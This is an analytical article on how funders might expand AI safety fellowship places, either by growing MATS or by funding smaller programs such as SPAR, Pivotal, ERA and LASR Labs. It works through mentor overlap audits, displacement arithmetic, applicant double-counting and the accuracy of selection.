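# One large AI safety fellowship or many smaller regional and specialized programs

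## AI safety fellowships and the choice between one program and many

An AI safety fellowship is a program, usually about three months long, in which participants do research on the risks of advanced AI under an experienced mentor. Fellows are often newcomers to the subject, such as students, software engineers, physicists and civil servants. The program supports them while they finish a first project, which then helps them find work in the field.

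A funder who wants more fellowship places can pay the biggest program to expand or fund separate ones. The choice affects what each place costs and who fills it.

### What a fellow receives

Mentorship is central to a fellowship. At MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a program in Berkeley and London, fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week and exchange messages in between. A mentor or mentor team and the fellows it selects make up a stream, and all the fellows in one round of a program make up a cohort.

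An hour a week with a mentor leaves a newcomer working alone most of the time, so most programs also employ research managers, who help fellows plan and finish their projects but do not set the research direction. At ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, England, the mentor is an outside expert on the fellow's subject, while the research manager is on ERA's staff and keeps the project moving, according to ERA's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

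For its winter 2027 cohort, MATS offers fellows a stipend of $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and travel. It also covers compute (the processors and AI models that experiments run on), paying up to $16,000 a month for technical work and up to $8,000 for other work. Many programs also provide a shared office and an extension phase for fellows who want to continue.

A software engineer applying for that winter cohort had to submit MATS's general application by September 6, 2026, with two long written answers, the names of two referees and a 20-minute reasoning test. Later in September, she took one or two standardized assessments, including a coding test of three to five hours, and ranked the streams she wanted to join. Mentors reviewed the applications to their streams in October and early November, often with their own interviews and work tests. MATS then combined the mentors' and applicants'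 rankings and sent offers by mid-November.

She starts on January 19, 2027. Her first weeks will depend on which stream she joins. In the summer 2026 cohort, one very large stream pooled mentors from Anthropic, OpenAI, the nonprofit Redwood Research and other organizations. Dozens of researchers pitched projects to the fellows, who had about a week to try some out before stating their preferences. In other streams, a single mentor proposes a few projects or assigns one. She will write a research plan midway through the program and present her results at a symposium at the end.

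The main phase ends on April 10. An extension of 6 to 12 months typically begins about two weeks later, and MATS accepts more than 80% of the fellows who apply for one. If she takes it, she will finish between late October 2027 and late April 2028, roughly 14 to 20 months after she first applied. Her prospects look good, since MATS reports that 75% of the alumni who finished before 2026 now work in AI safety or security. But an engineer who can get into MATS might have found such a job without it. A placement rate alone cannot show the program's counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the program.

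### Five programs, and two meanings of "largest"

MATS is the large program that a funder would consider expanding instead of funding separate programs. Those programs differ from MATS in more than size.

LASR (London AI Safety Research) Labs puts its fellows into teams of three or four, and each team must write and submit a paper. Pivotal, which works from the same London building, matches applicants with mentors during selection. *Applications Open* (2025) introduced this method; Pivotal previously chose fellows first and found them mentors afterwards. ERA still chooses fellows first. According to *About the Fellowship*, its staff develop project ideas with accepted fellows before matching them with mentors. For this comparison, all three count as small programs because each has its own staff, selection process and cohort, even though two of them share a building.

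The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) also runs separately from MATS, but it is large. Kairos (2026), the nonprofit that operates it, expected to accept well over 500 mentees in the fall 2026 round.

| Program | Length | Place | Time | Subject | Latest cohort size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 12 weeks (winter 2027) | Berkeley and London | Full-time | Seven tracks, from empirical and theoretical research to governance, security and biosecurity | 120 (summer 2026) |
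| SPAR | About 3 months | Remote | Part-time, typically 5–20 hours a week | Technical safety, governance, biosecurity | Well over 500 expected (fall 2026) |
| LASR Labs | 13 weeks | London | Full-time | Technical safety | No figure in its call for winter 2027 |
| Pivotal | 9 weeks | London | Full-time | Technical safety and governance | About 25 (summer 2026) |
| ERA | 10 weeks | Cambridge, England | Full-time | Technical safety, governance, technical governance | 30–35 planned (winter 2027) |

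The best available evidence for the number of participants at LASR Labs is an earlier call for applications, which mentions five groups in 2023. Five teams of the current size would make 15 to 20 people.

cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a personal directory, calls MATS the largest of these programs, while Kairos calls SPAR the largest. Both are right, by different measures. MATS is the largest full-time, in-person program, and its summer 2026 cohort of 120 fellows and 100 mentors was its biggest up to then. SPAR takes several times as many people, but they work remotely and part-time, alongside a degree or a job.

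The gap is narrower when measured in hours rather than participants. Over twelve weeks at 40 hours a week, 120 MATS fellows put in about 57,600 hours. Over the same period, 500 SPAR mentees put in between 30,000 and 120,000, so SPAR's total is higher only if its mentees average more than about ten hours a week. The hours also differ in the support that comes with them. SPAR has run with little staff support, and when Kairos advertised for a *Head of SPAR* in June 2026, it was still considering whether to pay stipends.

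All five belong to a much larger field. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of what organizations have published about hiring, Żurek (2026) expected 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to finish research programs in 2026. Żurek does not list the programs behind the figure. If SPAR is among them, its two 2026 rounds, with roughly 900 people, would make up more than a third of the total. Three MATS cohorts of 120 would total 360 fellows. Enlarging each cohort by half would add 180 places a year, a big change for MATS but a modest one for the field by headcount, at 7 to 9% of Żurek's total.

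### How the mix arose

MATS expanded by running cohorts more often and admitting more people to each. Its first autumn cohort, part of a move to three fellowships a year, ran from September 28 to December 4, 2026.

SPAR was on its fifth round when Kairos took it over in late 2024. By fall 2025 it had 309 mentees in 55 countries working on 80 projects, and by mid-2026 it was taking more than 400 mentees a round. Kairos ran it with only three employees as late as January 2026, because it had deliberately chosen programs in which an additional participant costs very little. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving has since given Kairos $50 million to cover two years of all its programs. Kairos is now hiring research managers for SPAR and no longer intends to hold down spending on things like compute. SPAR has been the cheapest large program in the field, but these changes will soon make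 it more expensive per person and perhaps better.

Pivotal's cohorts have grown from an average of 18 fellows across the first seven, which produced 129 alumni, to about 25 in summer 2026. It has also launched a Frontier Biodefense Fellowship with a cohort of at least 20.

AI companies also run fellowships. More than 200 people have taken part in Anthropic's four-month program since it began in early 2025, and over 35% of fellows from past cohorts went on to join the company. In April, OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot scheduled to run from September 2026 to February 2027, with fellows working in Berkeley or remotely. They will get mentors and computing credits but no access to the company's internal systems. Philanthropic funders don't have to pay for either program, but they do have to take both into account because Anthropic and OpenAI researchers also mentor at MATS.

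### Four ways to add places

A marginal place is a fellowship place beyond those already planned. A funder can create one in four ways, and programs tried all four in 2026.

1. Enlarge the flagship's cohorts. MATS takes more fellows into the tracks and offices it already has, either by adding streams or by asking mentors to take more people each. A third cohort in the year belongs here too.
2. Add flagship sites or tracks. The staff, name and application system stay the same, but the program reaches a new city or a new subject. MATS did this in *Autumn 2026*, when it ran tracks in biosecurity and in founding and field-building (starting organizations and bringing people into the field) for the first time.
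3. Enlarge an existing small program. ERA listed 26 people in *Our Fellows* for summer 2025 and plans 30 to 35 for winter 2027. PIBBSS (2026), which brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety, has added a cohort of about 20 in Cape Town to the one it held in London that summer.
4. Found a new program. OpenAI's fellowship is the recent example, though a company with its own researchers and money has a far easier start than a new nonprofit, which must hire a director and persuade mentors to trust a program with no alumni.

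The four options can be hard to tell apart in practice. Pivotal's biodefense fellowship looks like a new program to applicants because it has its own cohort and subject, but to a funder it is the third option because Pivotal's leadership and accounts already exist. The funder's view is the useful one here because the four options differ in how much has to be built from scratch.

### The case for one program and the case for many

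The case for the flagship program, MATS, starts with fixed costs, such as leadership, accounts and application software, which a program incurs whatever its cohort size. MATS has already paid for these, so most of the money for an additional place can go to the fellow. With 100 mentors in one cohort, an applicant with an unusual interest also has a fair chance of finding someone who shares it, and mentors can supervise projects jointly. A program of 25 can't easily match this. A new program also has to recruit its own research managers, whom Żurek found particularly hard to hire, and it may enroll people whom MATS would have taken anyway.

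The argument for many programs is that any single selection process makes mistakes. As Żurek points out, even the best methods of assessing candidates predict job performance only moderately well, so every program turns away some people it should have taken. An applicant who narrowly misses admission gains little if the same program adds a site in another city and reads applications the same way, whereas a separate program brings different readers and criteria. Żurek gives the example of MATS and Astra (a five-month fellowship in Berkeley), which look alike but may suit different candidates.

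Different formats also suit different people. An engineer who can't leave her job may manage ten hours a week at SPAR, and someone who works best in a group may do better at LASR Labs than alone with a mentor. MATS already allows remote participation in individual cases and will occasionally accept an exceptional candidate at 20 hours a week. But these are exceptions to a full-time program in two cities, while a program built around part-time or team research can make such arrangements standard.

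Both arguments depend on displacement, the share of a new program's mentors or fellows who would otherwise have joined another program. If displacement is low, a small program can justify a good deal of extra overhead, because it adds people the flagship would not have had. The overhead achieves very little when displacement is high. For example, a new program of 25 fellows adds no places overall if its mentors would otherwise have supervised 25 fellows at MATS.

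## Checking whether new places add mentors or only move them

A funder can pay for more stipends and desks within months, but experienced researchers take years to train. If senior mentors are the scarcest input, a new program that only takes mentors from MATS can't make up for that with cheaper administration or better selection, so it makes sense to check first where its mentors come from. The same check applies to MATS, which could fill a larger cohort with mentors from Pivotal or ERA.

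### How scarce senior supervisors are

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders from AI companies, nonprofits, for-profit safety organizations, think tanks, foundations and government bodies. Interviewees described many talented juniors entering the field and too few senior people to supervise them. Even organizations with money to hire held back, because a senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of the mentoring drops. They looked instead for people who needed almost no supervision, and gave most weight to recommendations from trusted colleagues who had worked with the candidate.

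These interviews are useful but limited evidence. MATS chose the organizations based on its own understanding of the field, and Teichman conducted, analyzed and wrote up all the interviews himself. He calls the result a synthesis of impressions and does not say how many interviewees named supervision as their main problem. Few of them worked in governance. MATS also has a stake in the answer, since it supplies mentorship and was asking for donations in the same post. Some of the larger organizations had the opposite problem, as they had enough capacity to grow but internal headcount limits stopped them from hiring.

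Żurek's review, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, agrees that senior researchers are scarce, and adds that someone can be an excellent research manager without being an excellent researcher. This isn't independent confirmation, because Żurek relies on Teichman's interviews for much of the point about mentors, and warns that most of the review draws heavily on publications by MATS and its co-executive director, Ryan Kidd. Żurek does cite separate supporting research by BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI safety. However, the review also reports that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, so something other than a shortage of mentors must sometimes limit them.

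The interviewees were mostly talking about supervising employees, which is a far bigger commitment than mentoring a fellow. If each of the 120 fellows in a twelve-week MATS cohort meets a mentor for one hour a week, the meetings take 1,440 hours in total. That is less than one researcher's working year of about 1,800 hours, or about 14 hours for each of the 100 mentors. Mentors also spend time answering messages, reading drafts and reviewing applications, and some meet their fellows for two or three hours a week. Even so, a senior researcher who can't take on another employee may well have time for a fellow. Mentors are scarce less because researchers lack time than because too few have both the judgment to direct someone else's research and the willingness to do it.

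### Auditing the overlap between two programs

A funder can get a first idea of how far two programs depend on the same people from their public pages.

1. Choose rounds from the same season, and list every mentor each program names.
2. Match the names, allowing for nicknames, accents and duplicates.
3. Divide the number of shared names by the length of the shorter list.
4. Look for the new program's mentors on the other program's lists from earlier years.
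5. Ask the mentors what they would have done if the new program had not existed.

Dividing by the shorter list matters when the programs differ in size. If a program with 20 mentors drew all of them from a program with 100, the overlap would be 100%, correctly showing that the smaller program added no new mentors. Dividing by the longer list would give 20%, making the overlap look small.

MATS and SPAR make a good test because both published names for early 2026. In summer 2025, MATS listed 46 confirmed mentors for its winter 2026 cohort. A later MATS call for applications added Sam Bowman, Nicholas Carlini and Richard Ngo, bringing the total to 49. SPAR listed 122 people for its spring 2026 round. These totals count Yonadav Shavit, who is Yo Shavit on one of the MATS lists, and Charles Martinet, whom SPAR listed twice, once each. None of the 49 MATS mentors appears on SPAR's list.

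MATS planned to run from January 5 to March 27, and SPAR's research period went from February 16 to May 16, so anyone mentoring in both rounds would have had two sets of fellows at once for almost six weeks.

MATS was still adding mentors when it published its first list, so the true overlap may be a little above zero. If MATS ended up with 80 mentors and five of the late additions also worked with SPAR, the overlap would be 6%, which is still low.

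A more serious problem is that shared names identify only the people who mentor in both programs. A funder should worry about mentors who left MATS for SPAR, but they would appear only on SPAR's list, so finding them requires looking at earlier years. MATS (2023) named 17 individual mentors for its winter 2023–24 cohort. Nine of them were also on the winter 2026 list, and none of the other eight were on SPAR's. On this evidence, SPAR has grown without taking mentors from MATS.

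That result probably doesn't carry over to other pairs of programs. SPAR accepts less experienced mentors than MATS does, and its part-time format may suit different people. Astra, which looks much more like MATS, would be a harder test.

The programs' mentors share employers much more often than the same person mentors for two programs. SPAR advertised spring mentors from Google DeepMind, the think tank RAND, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, a government body) and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior. Apollo's founder, Marius Hobbhahn, was on MATS's list for the same season. In the summer, AISI staff worked with fellows from at least three programs. MATS's *Summer 2026* lists AISI among the groups its fellows could join, and Pivotal (2026) lists it among its mentors' employers. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* includes a fellow working with Rob Kirk and Alex Souly,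 both of AISI.

Whether this matters depends on how AISI manages its staff. If each researcher decides whether to mentor, three programs may well find more willing mentors there than one would. If AISI allows its staff a fixed number of hours for outside fellows, the programs are splitting those hours even if they share no mentors. A funder can only find out which is true by asking AISI.

Some programs publish too little for an outsider to take even the first step. ERA names supervisors for only one of the 24 fellows it lists for summer 2026. It matches fellows with mentors after admitting them, so it has no final list to publish when applications open. ERA's *2024 Mentors* is too old to compare with a 2026 cohort. A funder considering a grant to ERA would have to ask it for the names.

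### From shared names to displacement

The last step of the audit supplies the number that matters. If a new program recruits M mentors, and d is the displacement among them, then

net new mentors = M(1 − d).

When d is 0, every mentor is an addition to the field. When d is 1, the program has only moved people around.

Many mentors will fall in between, because they would have mentored elsewhere but taken fewer fellows. Suppose a new program recruits 20 mentors who take two fellows each and asks them what they would have done without it.

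| Without the new program, the mentor would have supervised | Mentors | Displacement for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| One more fellow in another program | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Two more fellows in another program | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| **All mentors** | **20** | | **8** |

Here d is 8/20, or 0.4, so the program adds the equivalent of 20 × 0.6 = 12 mentors. The program will report 40 fellowship places, but the field gains only 24.

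Mentors who like a program may say no out of politeness when its staff ask, "Would you have mentored anyway?" It is better to ask where they would have mentored, how many fellows they would have taken, and whether they turned down an invitation from another program that season. If a mentor supervised two fellows at MATS in each of the past three years, a claim that they would not have mentored otherwise needs a good explanation, such as a move to another city.

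"Elsewhere" has to mean every other program, because a new governance fellowship in London could take mentors from ERA even if it took none from MATS. MATS's own growth needs the same test, because a funder who measures displacement only for the small program will favor MATS by default. If MATS added 20 mentors and five of them would otherwise have taken just as many fellows at Pivotal, its d would be 0.25 and its net gain would be 15 mentors.

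### Whether there are mentors to spare

The best evidence that more mentors are available comes from how MATS selects them. According to Kidd, MATS accepted every researcher who applied to mentor in summer 2022 but only 27% of those who applied for winter 2026. If the 49 known mentors are all it accepted for winter 2026, about 180 people applied and MATS rejected about 130. Both figures would be higher if the final list of mentors is longer.

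These people already wanted to supervise fellows. They also had time to apply elsewhere, since MATS had confirmed most of its known mentors by late August 2025 and SPAR took mentor applications from November 5 to December 5. A separate program that recruited mentors from this group would have a low d, at least with respect to MATS.

MATS may have had good reason to reject these mentors. Some may have proposed weak projects or had little experience supervising, and a fellow who spends three months on a badly chosen problem gains less than the count of places suggests. But rejection doesn't reliably indicate poor quality, because MATS picks some mentors to keep its research varied and so may pass over a good applicant whose subject it already covers. A new program could ask rejected mentors for the names of people they have supervised, and call those people.

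SPAR has a lower bar for mentors than MATS. It looks for people with at least the research experience of a late-stage PhD student or a former MATS fellow. More junior mentors must propose projects close to their existing research, and SPAR accepts undergraduates as mentors only in exceptional cases. SPAR can therefore accept many people whom MATS would be unlikely to choose, though its spring 2026 list also included well-known professors such as Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley. SPAR grew from 80 projects in fall 2025 to more than 130 the following spring. A program that depended on the few dozen best-known researchers in the field could hardly have grown that quickly.

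New mentors may also come from the large organizations that Teichman found were held back by headcount limits. A team that has a willing supervisor but no permission to hire can still take on a fellow whose stipend someone else pays.

The case for spare mentors looked weakest in governance, at least in 2024. Kidd said that year that MATS had approached seven governance and strategy researchers for summer 2023 and only one was interested. It tried again that winter with little success. For the next two cohorts, it wrote to 25 people, asking them to spread the word, and heard from seven more who were interested. MATS had enough money for its summer 2024 plans, and Kidd said the supply of mentors limited a larger move into governance.

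Kidd offered two explanations, with opposite implications for a funder. The first was that other fellowships, including those at RAND, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and ERA, were already making good use of the available people. In that case a new governance program would mostly compete with them, and d would be high. The second was that governance researchers might not want to be associated with MATS, because of its focus on alignment and its ties to a particular intellectual community in Berkeley. MATS could not recruit those researchers by growing, but a separate program with a different reputation might.

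Kidd also said that if ERA disappeared, MATS would do its best to support many of ERA's governance mentors. So at least some of them could probably work in either program, and splitting them between two programs doesn't by itself add mentors. This evidence is more than two years old, and MATS has since set up a full policy and governance track. A funder should ask the same researchers again before relying on either explanation.

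Fellowships run by AI companies also compete for technical mentors. Anthropic's researchers had their own stream at MATS in autumn 2026, so expanding either that stream or Anthropic's fellowship could leave fewer mentors for the other.

OpenAI's pilot may already have drawn some mentors away from MATS. OpenAI researchers shared the very large MATS stream in summer 2026, but the equivalent autumn stream was for Anthropic's mentors, and OpenAI's own fellowship was due to begin that September. The timing could easily be a coincidence, since MATS still named OpenAI and Redwood among the organizations mentoring its autumn fellows. But a funder paying to enlarge MATS should ask whether the companies intend to keep providing as many mentors.

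### How programs create mentors

Besides finding unused mentors or taking them from each other, programs can turn junior researchers into mentors over a few years. The discussion so far has left this out by treating the number of mentors as fixed, but it may be the strongest argument for running some programs that accept inexperienced researchers.

AI Safety Camp, a part-time online program, works this way. Its mentors, called research leads, each propose a project and run a team. One of its organizers contrasted it with MATS, where a few well-known mentors have very little time and everything else has to fit around them. The camp sets a lower bar for leads, so it can find many more of them and run a bigger program. Some are learning to lead while their team learns to do research. The organizer admitted that this creates potential problems, which the camp tries to plan for. People also move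 between leading and participating. One research lead came back the next year as a participant in someone else's project.

Similarly, SPAR (2025) told junior researchers that mentoring would let them "try their fit for leading research," and a later SPAR call listed experience managing research as a benefit for mentors. A PhD student with two mentees has to choose a problem that fits three months, divide up the work and notice when somebody is stuck. A student who is bad at this finds out before an organization hires her to run a team.

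Some testimony suggests that programs can develop new mentors. Kidd has said that several MATS alumni credit AI Safety Camp and SPAR with helping them develop as research leads. He has said that some MATS mentors credit MATS in the same way, including Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Google DeepMind. Nanda has mentored about 60 MATS fellows, so a program that produces one mentor like him adds more mentoring capacity than a typical small cohort uses.

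But these are the recollections of people who succeeded, and Nanda might have become a good mentor without MATS. A program could get better evidence by listing its first-time mentors and the applicants who narrowly missed out on mentoring, then checking two years later how many in each group supervise anyone. Until someone does this, a funder can treat training as a reason to prefer one program over a similar one, but can't credit it with a specific number of future mentors.

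A new SPAR mentor immediately adds a place for a mentee, but may need several years to become the kind of senior supervisor that Teichman's interviewees wanted. MATS may benefit from this training rather than SPAR, in which case SPAR's own results will understate its contribution.

Programs can also make better use of the mentors they have. At MATS, research managers meet most fellows and mentors every week. At Pivotal, each fellow has a weekly session with a mentor and another with a research manager, which covers project scoping and career planning. This saves the mentor's time for decisions that need a specialist. Research managers can also learn of problems sooner, because fellows may hide difficulties from a mentor who will later judge whether they deserve an extension. MATS has kept its support staff out of that evaluation for this reason.

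Some mentors divide the work within their own teams. One biosecurity mentor in MATS's autumn cohort offered a weekly meeting of 30 to 60 minutes and expected a postdoctoral researcher or PhD student from the same group to also give feedback about once a week. Another offered two half-hour meetings a week on strategy and warned applicants not to expect help with debugging code. Arrangements like these allow senior people who otherwise couldn't mentor to do so, provided someone else helps with the daily work.

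If a mentor has six hours a week and each fellow needs three, counting messages and drafts as well as meetings, she can take two fellows. If a research manager handles one of those three hours for each fellow, the mentor can take three fellows, which gives the program 50% more places from the same mentor. Group meetings also help, because the mentor can meet four fellows in the same hour she would spend with one.

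MATS doesn't seem to have used its research managers mainly for this purpose. It had only 1.2 fellows per mentor in summer 2026, though the ratio is hard to interpret because several mentors may share a project. Either the mentors don't want more fellows or MATS has chosen to give each fellow more support. In the second case, asking willing mentors to take one more fellow each may be the quickest way to enlarge the flagship. The risk, which Teichman's interviewees described, is that mentoring gets worse as each mentor takes on more people.

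Research managers are also scarce, so they need a separate audit. If a new program hires two of them away from MATS, MATS's mentors may have more to do, and comparing mentor lists won't reveal that loss. The new program would avoid this by hiring people who have managed research in universities or companies.

### What unpaid mentors can bargain for

Mentors at MATS are unpaid, and Kidd has described them as its main client. Fellows get stipends and housing, but the program can't run unless it is worth mentors' time. Mentors get help with their own research from people they have chosen. They can also observe a possible hire for months, which is valuable because people in the field trust direct experience of working with someone above almost any other evidence.

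SPAR makes mentors a similar offer. They write their own application questions, choose their mentees, and can reject every applicant if none fits. SPAR handles the advertising and administration, and project teams can apply for up to $30,000 for research expenses such as computing.

Because mentors are unpaid, programs have little control over them. MATS can't promise a funder that a particular researcher will return next year, and it can't assign a mentor to a small program that needs help. Agreements between programs to share mentors have to suit the mentors first. A researcher whom both MATS and Pivotal want can choose whichever offers better fellows, more computing power or less paperwork, or decline both and continue her own work.

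If a funder gives both programs money to make mentors better offers, they may end up bidding for the same researcher. She gets more computing power and perhaps does better research, but the field gains no mentor. The money adds mentoring capacity only if it persuades someone to mentor who otherwise wouldn't, or persuades a current mentor to take another fellow.

A small program is likely to lose if it competes with MATS for the same mentors, because MATS is better known and has far more applicants. It has a better chance with researchers whom MATS serves badly, such as a civil servant who can spare an hour a week but wants no connection with Berkeley, or a lab head in a city with no fellowship. These researchers are also the least likely to have mentored for MATS without the new program. Before paying for a first cohort, a funder could get the names of the program's first ten mentors and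 call each one to ask what they would do if it never opened.

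## Checking whether separate programs reach different applicants

A program that has found its own mentors still has to find fellows. It can help even with an ordinary selection process if it reaches people who would never have applied to MATS. If all its applicants also apply to MATS, it can help only by choosing different people than MATS does.

### Counting people instead of applications

MATS had 2,203 applicants for its summer 2026 cohort, according to MATS (2026), an unsigned May 10 analysis of its application data. *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, one of the reports in that analysis, lists 126 offers (5.7% of applicants) and another 63 people on the waitlist. *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, another of the reports, shows that none of the four previous cohorts drew more than 1,454 completed applications.

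Demand for SPAR has risen faster. Kairos received 6,000 applications for the fall 2026 round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. There were 500 places, or one for every 12 applications. Many of the additional applications were weak. The number of strong ones also grew, but more slowly. Pivotal typically accepts about 3% of its applicants, so a cohort of 25 implies more than 800 applicants.

Together, the three programs drew about 9,000 applications for roughly 650 places. The number of applicants is certainly smaller, because many people apply to several programs. One applicant, who blogs as yeedrag, applied to seven in one year and would be counted seven times in a total for the field. Adding up rounds of the same program also counts some people more than once. *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26% of MATS's summer 2026 applicants had applied to an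 earlier cohort.

Double counting applicants makes a shortage of places look worse than it is. Suppose the same 1,000 people apply to five programs, and each program admits 30 of them. Each program reports a 3% acceptance rate and 970 rejections, for a total of 4,850 rejections. But if no one is admitted twice, 150 people get a place and 850 miss out. A funder who hears that five programs turned away thousands of applicants needs to know how many of them applied to more than one program.

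### What past fellows' careers reveal

*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* by Christopher Clay has the best public data on how many fellows attend more than one program. In summer 2025, Clay went through the profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine programs, including MATS, GovAI, ERA, Pivotal and PIBBSS. Of these fellows, 139 (21.5%) had attended at least one other fellowship, with 12.4% attending one beforehand and 11.1% afterwards.

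Clay took the 12.4% as a sign that fellowships mostly recruit people from outside the usual sequence of programs. The true share is probably higher, because the dataset includes only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, and Clay suspects that these people often leave less competitive programs off their profiles.

Even an accurate figure would be little help in estimating how many applicants the programs share. Suppose two programs have the same 2,000 applicants, and each admits 100 of them at random in different seasons. On average, only five people would attend both, so the programs would share 5% of their fellows despite sharing all of their applicants.

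The data are more useful for showing the order in which people attend programs. About 20% of ERA's fellows went on to another fellowship, and 9.5% had come from one. At MATS, 15.1% had attended another program first and only 6.9% did so afterwards. MATS overlapped most with SPAR, with 13 people attending both. So some small programs prepare people for MATS, though people can also attend a smaller program after MATS. ERA's summer 2026 cohort, for example, includes a researcher with a PhD who had already completed both LASR Labs and MATS.

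Clay thought it inefficient for more than a tenth of fellows to do another fellowship. A reader replied that some people may need six months rather than three to change careers. Either way, a second fellowship uses a place that a newcomer could have had, so 25 new places will usually bring fewer than 25 new people into the field.

Clay also estimated that about 80% of the alumni were working in AI safety, similar to the share MATS has reported for its own alumni. This estimate is too rough to rank one program above another. Clay made it quickly, relying partly on AI tools and partly on personal judgment, with no formal definition of AI safety work. People who left the field may also be less likely to list a fellowship on LinkedIn.

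### How well a single selection works

If MATS could reliably identify the best applicants, a second program choosing from the same pool would get only people MATS had rightly rejected. The case for separate selections therefore depends on how often MATS misjudges applicants.

MATS's mentors rate their fellows on subject skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. The May analysis, whose author is unnamed, tested how well application information predicted those ratings. The information explained 8% of the variation in one cohort, 34% in the next and 26% in the third. The analysis's summary gives the figure as under 25%, which is true only of the first cohort.

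*What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* covers three small cohorts of 57, 67 and 55 fellows. With so few people, a model that uses several features will seem to explain some of the variation even if every feature is random noise. Seven to nine features, about as many as the author used for the two later cohorts, would explain roughly 10 to 17% of the variation by chance. Unless the author corrected for this, the 8% is about what noise would produce, and the two higher figures are too high. The two later cohorts also had scores from staff who had read the applications centrally, which the first cohort lacked, so human reading may account for part of the improvement.

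The coding test did worse. Applicants with higher scores were more likely to get in. In a random pair of one admitted and one rejected applicant, the admitted one would have the higher score 70 to 78% of the time, depending on the cohort, compared with 50% if scores were unrelated to admission. But among the fellows, scores had almost no relationship with mentors' ratings. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* (CodeSignal supplied the test) reports correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02 for the three cohorts, and recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight. MATS still kept a coding test for winter 2027.

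MATS's selection could be much better than random despite these results, because mentors rate only the people who got in, and those people are unusually alike. Suppose a score explains 25% of the variation in research ability across all applicants, and a program admits the top 5.7% by that score alone. If both score and ability follow a bell curve, the score will explain only about 5% of the variation among the people admitted. The score worked well, but the program has already used it to reject most of the people it could identify as weak.

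The MATS data show this effect. For summer 2026, MATS gave many applicants a single score that combined research skills, technical ability and soft skills. The author used the same kind of pairwise comparison to test whether the score predicted which applicants a stream would rank. The prediction was correct for 82% of pairs across the whole pool, but only 68% of pairs among applicants who had already passed the central screening.

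Admission distorts the coding result in another way. Fellows who got in with poor coding scores usually had other strengths, such as good publications, and these can hide any benefit of being good at coding. The result is a reason to doubt the test, but it doesn't prove that the test is useless. Finding out would require admitting some applicants regardless of their scores.

The author thinks reviewers can use applications to identify people who are unlikely to succeed, but that ranking the top fifth is largely guesswork. This seems right, and a second program would find its fellows in that top fifth. In summer 2026, MATS streams invited 519 people to a work test or interview and ranked only 189 of them. Each of the other 330 had interested at least one mentor, and some of them were probably as good as people who got in.

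### What several selections add

If a strong applicant has a 40% chance of an offer at each of three programs, and the programs decide independently, the chance that all three reject her is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. She therefore has about a 78% chance of at least one offer. If the three programs always reach the same decision, applying to all of them gives her the same 40% chance as applying to one.

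This comparison exaggerates the benefit. If three programs made offers to the same people, most offers would be declined, because nobody can attend three programs at once. The programs would then make offers further down their lists, and our applicant's chances would rise. A fair comparison has to fill the same number of places each time.

Suppose 100 strong applicants and 2,000 weaker ones apply to all three programs. At each program, a strong applicant has a 40% chance of an offer and a weaker one has a 1% chance. Three independent programs would fill about 138 places. The table compares these programs with two other ways of filling those places, assuming that reviewers' errors follow a bell curve and that everyone with an offer accepts one.

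| Method of selection | Strong fellows | Weaker fellows |
|---|---|---|
| One review of each application, used for every place | 62 | 76 |
| Three programs, each with its own independent review | 78 | 59 |
| One program that averages three independent reviews | 94 | 44 |

Three programs do better than one review because a strong applicant whom one reviewer misjudges gets two more chances. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) proves a more general version of this result for employers and colleges. In its model, a large number of independent selectors together choose almost exactly the best applicants, even though each one is often wrong, as long as very large mistakes are rare enough. A shared evaluation can do worse even if it is more accurate than any of the separate ones.

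But the last row of the table shows the best result of the three, and it needs only one program. The benefit comes from independent reviews, so a flagship can get more of it by having three people read each application without seeing each other's scores. A funder who cares only about selection errors should consider paying MATS for more reviewers before paying for a new organization.

MATS already has some independence of this kind because each stream ranks its own applicants, so an applicant whom one mentor misjudges can still appeal to another. *Convergent & exploratory analyses* reports a typical correlation of only about 0.20 between a stream's ranking and the central score. Some streams followed the score closely, while others seemed to prefer applicants with low scores.

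However, only 804 of the 2,203 applicants reached the streams. MATS removed the rest using central scores, with a language model grading applications against written criteria. In earlier cohorts, each stream had reviewed its own applicants. Central review saves mentors a lot of reading, but if the model wrongly gives an applicant a low score, no mentor sees the application. A separate program gives that person another chance.

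How much additional programs improve an applicant's chances depends on whether the programs decide independently. Astra lets applicants reuse their references and coding scores from MATS, so a lukewarm reference can count against the same person twice. Most programs also look at the same résumé and publications. Adding programs must therefore help less than the table suggests, and it would help even less if they all began screening applications with similar language models.

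yeedrag's experience suggests that some independence remains. MATS turned yeedrag down, while Astra, ERA and SPAR all made offers. SPAR's came only after an initial rejection. The two mentors who had interviewed yeedrag got in touch, surprised at the result, and it emerged that there had been a misunderstanding about how selection worked. One applicant can't show how often such reversals happen. MATS and two or three other programs could find out by comparing their decisions on the people who applied to all of them.

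### What extra selections cost

Each new program adds to the time applicants spend applying. One applicant, yeedrag, logged 22 hours on MATS, 17.5 on Astra, 9 on SPAR and 3.5 on ERA. All seven of yeedrag's applications took about 61 hours in total, counting only once the coding test that MATS and Astra shared.

Rejected applicants spend most of this time. At a 3% acceptance rate, a program has about 33 applicants for each place. Pivotal's main form takes most people under an hour, and each mentor's section takes another 15 to 30 minutes. If the average applicant spends an hour and a half, applicants together spend about 50 hours for each place. A fellow working 40 hours a week for nine weeks works 360 hours, so the applications for each place take about a seventh as much time as the fellow's research.

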